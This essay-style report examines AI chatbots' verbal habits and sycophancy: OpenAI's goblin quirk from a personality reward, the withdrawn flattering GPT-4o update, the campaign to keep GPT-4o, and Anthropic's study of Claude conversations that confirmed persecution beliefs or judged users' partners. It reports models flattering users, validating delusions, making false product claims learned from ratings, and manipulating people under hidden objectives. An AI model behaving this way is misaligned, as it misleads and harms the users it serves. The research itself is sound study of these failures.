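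A style can also spread to places where it does damage. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training a model to write small software tools. Early in training, code divided into several helper functions tended to earn high rewards because it passed more tests. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helper functions even when the name it had declared for the tool no longer matched any of them, which made the tool fail. The paper warns that the reward alone would hardly have revealed the problem, which was visible in a separate count of mismatched names.

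### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 missed it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows what happened when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in typed characters and got a picture that looks more like a goblin.

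Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog on 28 April. Anyone could read it, because OpenAI had posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub with the rest of Codex's files, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains.

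People found it very funny. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that GPT-6 should get "extra goblins", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* says OpenAI decided to publish an explanation because the public was talking about the goblins so much. The amusement therefore seems to have led to a detailed public account of the fault, though OpenAI had already found the cause and begun the repair. The account includes a command for removing the instruction, for people who want the goblins back.

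### Whether charm delayed the repair

OpenAI writes that the goblins "were funny at first", but that the growing number of employee reports became concerning. So staff reported the habit even though they found it funny. Still, about four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality, and the delay mattered because GPT-5.5 began training during it.

Charm may have contributed to that delay, but the only reason OpenAI gives is that goblins weren't common enough to look alarming. A developer that didn't find them funny might have waited too, because a stray metaphor does less harm than a false fact or a needless refusal. The complaints about overfamiliarity offer a partial comparison, since they prompted an investigation straight away, while the goblins were only an addition to it. But overfamiliarity may have been far more common, and OpenAI doesn't say how long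 it took to correct.

The case also doesn't show that users' ratings caused the habit. OpenAI traced it to a reward for the Nerdy personality, whereas users' ratings did play a part in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before OpenAI published its explanation, some people guessed that human raters were responsible. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from that time, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a couple of raters "must have been really into it" and that training had exaggerated their approval. A later note on the page credits him with being right. He was right that training had overemphasised a reward, but OpenAI doesn't describe how it built that reward, so nobody outside the company can tell whether raters' fondness for goblins contributed.

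Individual users could encourage or suppress goblins in their own conversations. A commenter on the same post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked the goblins. Goblins and tiny hats then turned up "every other turn". The TidBITS writer was also amused, but he added a line to his personal settings telling ChatGPT not to mention goblins. Neither describes sending feedback to OpenAI. If the setting works, the writer's later conversations will look like those of a user who never had the problem. His article did make the fault public, which most people who change a setting don't do.

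### A delightful quirk or a warning

People who regard the goblins as a quirk argue mainly that they did little harm. OpenAI itself says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The TidBITS examples suggest that the harm was small but real. TidBITS calls the phrases "inscrutable", and a reader looking for an explanation would struggle to work out what ChatGPT meant by "The shiny box is doing goblin math behind a receptionist voice."

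*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the episode as a warning. The title refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that is told to make paperclips and converts everything it can reach into them. The essay argues that one part of that story, a narrow reward producing behaviour far outside its intended setting, needs no superintelligence and has now happened in a commercial product, though it doesn't claim that ChatGPT resembles Bostrom's system. People noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. Most such side effects, such as a change in how often a model uses a tool or how confident it sounds, would be harder to see, and the essay says they are probably much more common.

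The first half of this argument is well supported, both by OpenAI's measurements with and without the Nerdy prompt and by Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The second half is a reasonable guess, since nobody has counted the less visible habits. The essayist also understates the repair by describing it as asking the model nicely. OpenAI had also removed the reward and filtered the data. The first investigation started with complaints about overfamiliarity, a diffuse quality, rather than with a noun, though the noun made the cause much easier to trace.

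Even a habit as simple as using one word where it doesn't belong may not appear when someone asks about that word. For *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the tester spent about an hour trying to make GPT models talk about goblins. In ten attempts at a conversation about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned them. Asked ten times for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", it chose "garden" nine times. The tester took this as evidence against the idea that human-feedback training had produced the habit. But Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had plotted the use of creature words across its traffic and confirmed that the habit was real. The tester's questions were short and about goblins or fantasy, whereas the TidBITS phrases came from a long conversation about slides.

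### Verbal habits after the goblins

OpenAI's goblin figures stop at GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether filtering the training data removed the habit from later models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has a section on "collaboration style". Wu and colleagues describe a note on the same two models in which OpenAI addresses stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unhelpful detail. The note uses selected examples, which show what the company was aiming for but not how often the habits still occur.

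In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported that ChatGPT had acquired another habit, unexpected swearing. Many users complained and shared screenshots from quite ordinary conversations, according to the Russian report *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (Hi-News.ru, 2026). The change coincided with a new model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a cause.

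Other companies' models also have verbal habits, and users often describe them less affectionately. The newsletter Confluence (2026) loved the voice of Claude 3 in 2024, but by August 2026 it found that talking with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could be "insufferable". It calls their style "Claudese", whose signature expressions include "load-bearing". Because the models were different, we can't tell how much of this change came from Claude's writing and how much from the writers losing patience.

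Wu and colleagues collected similar observations about models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026. Users of xAI's Grok 4.7 described long preambles, a forced rhythm and recurring vocabulary. A discussion of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash included criticism of its coined expressions and convoluted sentences, but also praise for technical work it had completed. Comparable measurements of the newest models were scarce, so nobody can say which company's models have the worst habits.

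The same review describes how developers responded to two faults that nobody seems to have found charming. Anthropic addressed users' complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and said that the model now put its main point earlier. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September, found that it kept repeating identical tool calls, and replaced it with a corrected version three days later. Xiaomi responded much faster than OpenAI did to the goblins, but a repeated tool call is also easier to define and more likely to interrupt someone's work.

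Developers and researchers can seldom trace a verbal habit to its source as precisely as OpenAI did. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because of language models. It found no evidence that the models' architecture, choice of algorithm or training data explained the overuse. Comparisons between models pointed towards training on human preferences, according to Wu and colleagues, but an exploratory study with human participants was inconclusive.

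Habits of sentence structure are even harder to count. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a study of epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a writer makes a statement and immediately replaces it with a grander one. One of his examples is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The study found early signs that models overuse the figure in some kinds of writing and underuse it in others. A developer who counted it across all of a model's answers might therefore find a normal total, even if people reading one kind of text saw it constantly.

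## The GPT-4o update that users liked and testers doubted

Unearned praise is harder to search for than the word "goblin", and the people who receive it may not want it removed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

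The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released that week, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said its engineers had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse.

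### How separate improvements can add up to flattery

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial when tested alone.

For example, suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and a candid answer earns one point more in total reward than a flattering one. Suppose also that three changes each reduce the candid answer's lead by 0.4 points. Tested alone, each change leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead.

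Using the earlier goblin formula with β at 0.5, training before the changes cuts the odds of the flattering answer to about a seventh of their starting value. With all three changes, training raises the odds by about half.

Engineers can weaken the primary reward in this way without touching it. If they add a second reward with weight w, then

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but two points lower on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The flattering answer scores higher overall once w, the weight on that feedback relative to the primary reward, exceeds 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

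### Why the checks failed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but such tests can easily miss sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found this with a later model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it one system prompt that told it to put accuracy first and another that told it to agree with the user even at the cost of accuracy. It scored between 53% and 54% on a standard knowledge test under both. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, its accuracy was 81.9% under the first prompt and 8.7% under the second.

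OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before releasing models, although it had instructed them to avoid it and had researchers working on related problems. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, which doesn't include flattery that ordinary users enjoy.

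The update did well in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that one candidate, which staff came to call HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The product team had come to treat the return rate as an important measure. Users' enjoyment of the flattery could explain both results, but so could better answers. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

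Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times's sources remember a clearer warning. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts may describe the same events, since excessive validation is a matter of tone and a Slack discussion isn't a formal finding.

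OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' unease, and has since called that the wrong decision. But it hasn't said how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken them this time.

### Praise that people laughed at

When the update reached everyone, OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries include this exchange among the first reactions to Friday's release, before OpenAI decided on Sunday to withdraw the update.

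The person who asked about the cafe knew the idea was bad, so the answer was obviously wrong and funny. Joke prompts like this give other people an example they can quickly understand and try for themselves. Someone who believed in the idea might have felt flattered and clicked thumbs-up, which would raise the ratings.

The size of the audience also mattered. If one user in 10,000 posted a complaint or a joke (an invented figure), a full release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce 50,000 posts. An A/B test with 100,000 users would produce ten, by people who might not know that anyone else had seen the same thing.

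It isn't clear how much credit the jokes deserve. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, but doesn't separate mockery from ordinary complaints or thumbs-downs. Many people who complained were simply annoyed.

Public ridicule also did little to reduce milder flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted GG among the updates that were "too sycophant-y and annoying", but the company kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

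The first warnings about the model's behaviour had come in March, in admiring emails to Altman and other executives. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A count of complaints would have missed these emails because the senders weren't reporting a fault.

The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute all these cases to one version, and the cases can't show how often flattery contributed.

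### How people rate flattering answers

Several experiments have since tested whether people give flattering answers better ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal advice, with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either supported or criticised that person's conduct.

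In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

Across the three experiments, people rated the supportive answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People also trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Afterwards, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

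Many participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", though its mistakes flattered them. But the other chatbot criticized what people had done, so we can't tell from the experiments how much participants liked being praised and how much they disliked being criticized.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral version of a chatbot. The flattering version made people feel more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more valued (by 0.73), but people's ratings of the practical advice and new perspectives they got did not differ significantly between the two versions.

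In another of their experiments, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

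A similar preference appears in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. They first recorded people's views and certainty, as Tech Policy Press explains. Naveed and Fain list the study among those in which people preferred sycophantic answers, and note that the conversations made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views.

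Naveed and Fain's own results complicate the picture. They compared GPT-5.4-mini without any special instructions with three versions that had prompts: an objective one, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Before letting people use them, they tested all four automatically:

| Version | Accuracy when a user pushes a wrong answer | Accepts the user's framing | Tells both sides of a conflict they are not at fault |
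|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | 63% |

Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

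If extra flattery gains nothing, HH's win in its A/B test is puzzling. With about 50 people per version, the experiment may have missed a small advantage that a company would detect among far more users. HH also differed from its competitors in more than flattery. The ratings of the objective version may reflect its manner as much as its accuracy, because Naveed and Fain changed both in their prompts and measured accuracy in a separate task.

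People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button aren't asked about sycophancy. Some people notice the flattery and welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who valued the chatbot's validation as a form of therapy, and others who lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery.

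### Whether thumbs belong in training

OpenAI defended thumbs data as often useful. This is most convincing for thumbs-downs, since a thumbs-up may only mean that an answer was pleasant to read. OpenAI said in its first account that it would change how it collected feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop using either kind of rating.

Critics object to training models to win approval at all. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can exploit quirks in the people judging it, so that its answers look better without being better. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, and that developers have little reason to resist this because flattery brings users back. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes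 to how companies develop and train models.

Measuring users' satisfaction over a longer period may not keep developers from rewarding flattery either. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every other day for three weeks. The flattering version made people feel more understood than the neutral one did from the start, and the gap widened. Its users also became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), which a survey about the chatbot would not detect.

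The experiments behind the critics' case measured ratings and intentions, but none trained a model on the ratings it collected. OpenAI did use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update, but it made other changes too, so we can't tell what the thumbs reward would have done alone. The update does show that a developer needs some independent measure of sycophancy before adding such a reward.

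### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

There is some evidence of improvement. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions where 50% would be neutral. They tested a small model outside ChatGPT, so the figure may not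 apply to the product most people use.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because of a model's behaviour. A cancelled release might leave no public trace, and a model could improve through better training alone. The company also still cared about the measures that had favoured HH. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

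### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user dismissed the argument that GPT-5 was smarter, writing that "a lot of smart people are assholes". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings were.

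Attachment clearly didn't stop these people from complaining publicly and repeatedly. But they often complained about GPT-5's coldness, and some of what they disliked may have been the reduction in flattery. A developer counting complaints would have mistaken that fix for a new fault.

GPT-4o's devoted users also paid close attention to how it behaved. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that people discussed how GPT-4o had changed as well as whether they could keep it. One dispute was about ChatGPT switching to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had selected. Devoted users may therefore be unusually good at noticing changes but also unusually tolerant of faults the model has always had. Public posts can't settle whether they are more tolerant, because the posts don't show which of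 GPT-4o's errors people noticed but didn't report.

Some researchers consider the attachment a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper suggests reading the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. Lai's results only partly support that reading, because some users had built their work around the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that they needed time to move creative projects.

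OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that may be a share of all users, including the many on free accounts, who couldn't choose it. The company also said feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliarity preceded the goblin count, but OpenAI doesn't link that overfamiliarity to the feedback.

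The campaign was still going in October 2026. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Developers can still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that access ends in January 2027.

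Publishing the weights could also help people study GPT-4o's faults, if OpenAI released the right version. Wu points out that the most recent fixed version available to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI withdrew the later, changing version in February 2026, so outside researchers can't rerun the versions that flattered people in the spring of 2025.

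## Claude's thumbs data: harmful conversations that users rated well

OpenAI thought thumbs feedback had probably made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but it gave no figures in its explanations for how users rated flattering answers. Anthropic has published ratings data for Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users were unusually likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations that risked misleading them or taking decisions out of their hands. Ratings were well below average when users said they regretted relying on Claude.

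The study measures whether users approved of flattering and unnoticed errors, not whether errors amused them. Its rules exclude most charming errors. Distortion doesn't include wrong calculations, faulty code, role-play, or flattery that users see through but enjoy. A conversation like Kieran Healy's about "blueberry" would not have qualified.

### Three kinds of potential harm

Sharma and colleagues call people "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could cause one of these problems.

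Reality distortion potential means Claude could leave someone with false beliefs. In one group of conversations, users presented technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain".

A conversation has value judgment distortion potential when a user relies on Claude to tell them what is right or wrong. Some users described their relationships and asked Claude to judge them, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave.

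Action distortion potential arises when people hand over decisions that depend on their own values. For example, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and advised users to wait three or four hours before replying. Users appeared to send the messages unchanged.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000 or so. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

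| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions handed over to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (roughly 8%) and occurred in fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

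The severe rates are especially uncertain. To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But if Opus 4.5 wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those errors would account for the whole severe rate for distorted beliefs. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low.

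### How users rated them

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, but it keeps them longer if users share them by clicking a thumb. Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 of these shared conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in the same way. They compared each group's positivity rate with the overall rate of 79.8%.

The positivity rate was above this baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. When users had acted on Claude's word or adopted a moral judgment from it, and regretted doing so, the rate was well below the baseline. The patterns were consistent across subject areas, so the result doesn't simply reflect people rating personal advice more highly than code.

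Sharma and colleagues argue that if users noticed and disliked this kind of influence, their ratings should show it. However, the grader is more likely to flag conversations with contented users, because its instructions treat a user's objections as a sign of lower potential and describe severe reality distortion as a case where the user rarely pushes back. Suppose Claude tells two people that a neighbour is spying on them through the television, and one believes it while the other argues. The grader is more likely to flag the believer's conversation, and the believer is also more likely to click thumbs-up. Flagged conversations could therefore have a high positivity rate even if many people disliked such answers.

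Timing may also have widened the gap. The monthly positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially from June. More of them therefore came from months when users gave higher ratings overall. If, hypothetically, flagged conversations were twice as common from June onwards, this alone would give them a positivity rate of about 80.7%, roughly a point above the baseline, so timing could explain a gap of that size but not a large one.

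The same problem affects another result in the paper. In months when mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations had moderate or severe potential (a correlation of 0.92). Any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated, so this may not mean that users are drawn to such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation could appear even if users disliked such conversations in every subject area.

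Users choose whether to rate, and they may be more likely to do so when a conversation goes very well or very badly. The thumbs buttons also appear under individual answers, whereas the grades cover the whole conversation up to that point. For example, someone might click thumbs-up for a useful recipe at the end of a long discussion about being followed.

The ratings also don't show whether users would have preferred a more candid answer, because they never saw one. Cheng and colleagues partly filled this gap with randomised experiments, in which supportive answers got higher ratings than critical ones. The Decoder reports that neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI counteracted the effects of flattery.

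### Regret and the fall in ratings

The definition of these cases also partly explains the low ratings. A conversation counted as actual action distortion only if it showed that the user had done something because of Claude and regretted or resented it. One such user told Claude, "you made me do stupid things". The rule for value judgments was similar. Users who sent a message Claude wrote and were pleased with the result, or regretted it without telling Claude, didn't count. The low positivity rate therefore describes users who told Claude they regretted relying on it, not everyone who took its advice.

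For false beliefs, the grader accepted statements of conviction, such as "you've opened my eyes", even if the user expressed no regret. Such statements are close to a thank-you. Most of these users kept believing what Claude had told them, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down.

The result for value judgments is the least secure. Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases in the December sample, and they couldn't find a real example to test their grading instructions on. In the same sample, about 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because people may not return to the conversation to say what went wrong.

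When someone rates an answer also matters. Suppose a woman asks Claude to draft a message to her ex-partner, gives the draft a thumbs-up on Monday, sends it, and regrets it on Tuesday. The analysis covers only the conversation up to the answer she rated, so she counts as satisfied. If she had waited until Tuesday to rate it, she might have counted as dissatisfied.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this difference by asking people to rate the same conversation twice. The 200 participants shopped in an imaginary store, where each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which products met it. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as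 regret.

The researchers compared two versions of the chatbot. They had trained one on ratings from the end of each conversation, and the other on ratings that also took into account a simulated outcome of the purchase. During training, a language model stood in for the human raters. The results with real people, with ratings out of 5, were as follows:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
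|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before users knew the outcome, the two chatbots looked equally good to them, even though the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims about the products. The study is stronger evidence than the Claude data that ratings fall once people discover the consequences, because the researchers didn't select participants for having expressed regret. But a buyer can easily see that a product lacks an 8K screen, while someone who leaves a partner on Claude's advice may never find out whether the advice was wrong.

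People may also become more critical before anything has gone wrong, if someone points out what the chatbot is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot with a hidden objective, and some had its manipulation pointed out to them as they talked. The beliefs of this group moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective, and they judged its intentions, ethics and reliability less favourably. Their lower opinion of the chatbot may partly reflect being told that it was manipulative. The paper also warns that people can recognise manipulation and still follow the advice.

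### A test of the reward model

Thumbs-up ratings would do the most damage if training turned them into rewards. To see whether Anthropic's training might do this, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a bad answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce a bad answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used Opus 4.5 to judge which answers supported the distortion. Then they applied best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model scores N answers and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the reward model's preferences have more influence on which answer they keep.

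Suppose a share p of the answers support the distortion. The share among the answers they keep would then be

no preference: p

always prefers such answers: 1 − (1 − p)^N

always avoids such answers: p^N

If p is 30% and N is 4, these come to 30%, 76% and 0.8%. In the actual test, the share stayed roughly level as N rose to 32, so the reward model neither strongly favoured such answers nor discouraged them.

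This tempers the conclusion from the thumbs data. Users' approval of a harmful answer doesn't automatically become a reward for it, because developers can also train reward models on other evidence. The paper doesn't establish that Anthropic used these thumbs in training. But a reward model that doesn't favor or penalize harmful answers wouldn't remove the problem either. If Claude supported a distortion in 30% of its answers, choosing the highest-scoring ones would leave the share at about 30%.

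The test may have missed a real preference. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.5 sometimes judged answers differently for no apparent reason, and such random errors would make any preference look weaker. Strong preferences in opposite directions could also cancel out across conversations, leaving an average that shows no preference.

Some of the answers that counted as supporting a distortion were hardly errors. In one example, an overwhelmed user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In both answers, the chatbot tells the user to stop and eat. One is a series of orders, and the reward model scored it 0.838. The other adds that the user knows their own body and work best, and scored −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, the predicted chance that people would choose the orders is about 73%. That preference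 seems reasonable, since the user had asked for a decision.

### Using the conversations instead of the clicks

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a response to the study, proposes teaching people to recognise these patterns. It finds that the aims of an existing approach to AI literacy match the three kinds of distortion better than they match emotional attachment or dependence. Its author suggests that learning how AI works might make people less likely to treat it as an authority or a partner, but calls this speculative.

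Anthropic's follow-up, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined Claude's behavior in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The sycophancy rate was twice as high when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Users' objections may have pressed Claude into agreeing here, though objections are often useful complaints.

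To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people had pushed back, and had Claude produce two answers to each. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, so this part of the training didn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. It selected conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each one as if the new model had written Claude's replies, and graded its next response. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic looked for sycophancy in the text, even a conversation with a thumbs-up could help expose the problem. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came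 from the new training data, because many things change between models. The test also covered only conversations that users chose to rate.

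## Which errors lower a rating: crowdworkers and false facts

To measure how much each kind of error lowers a rating, researchers need two judgments of the same answers, one of their errors and one of their overall quality. Thumbs clicks alone don't provide both. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected both in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The study is early, and companies have long since replaced the models it tested, but it covers ten error classes at once.

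### What each error costs

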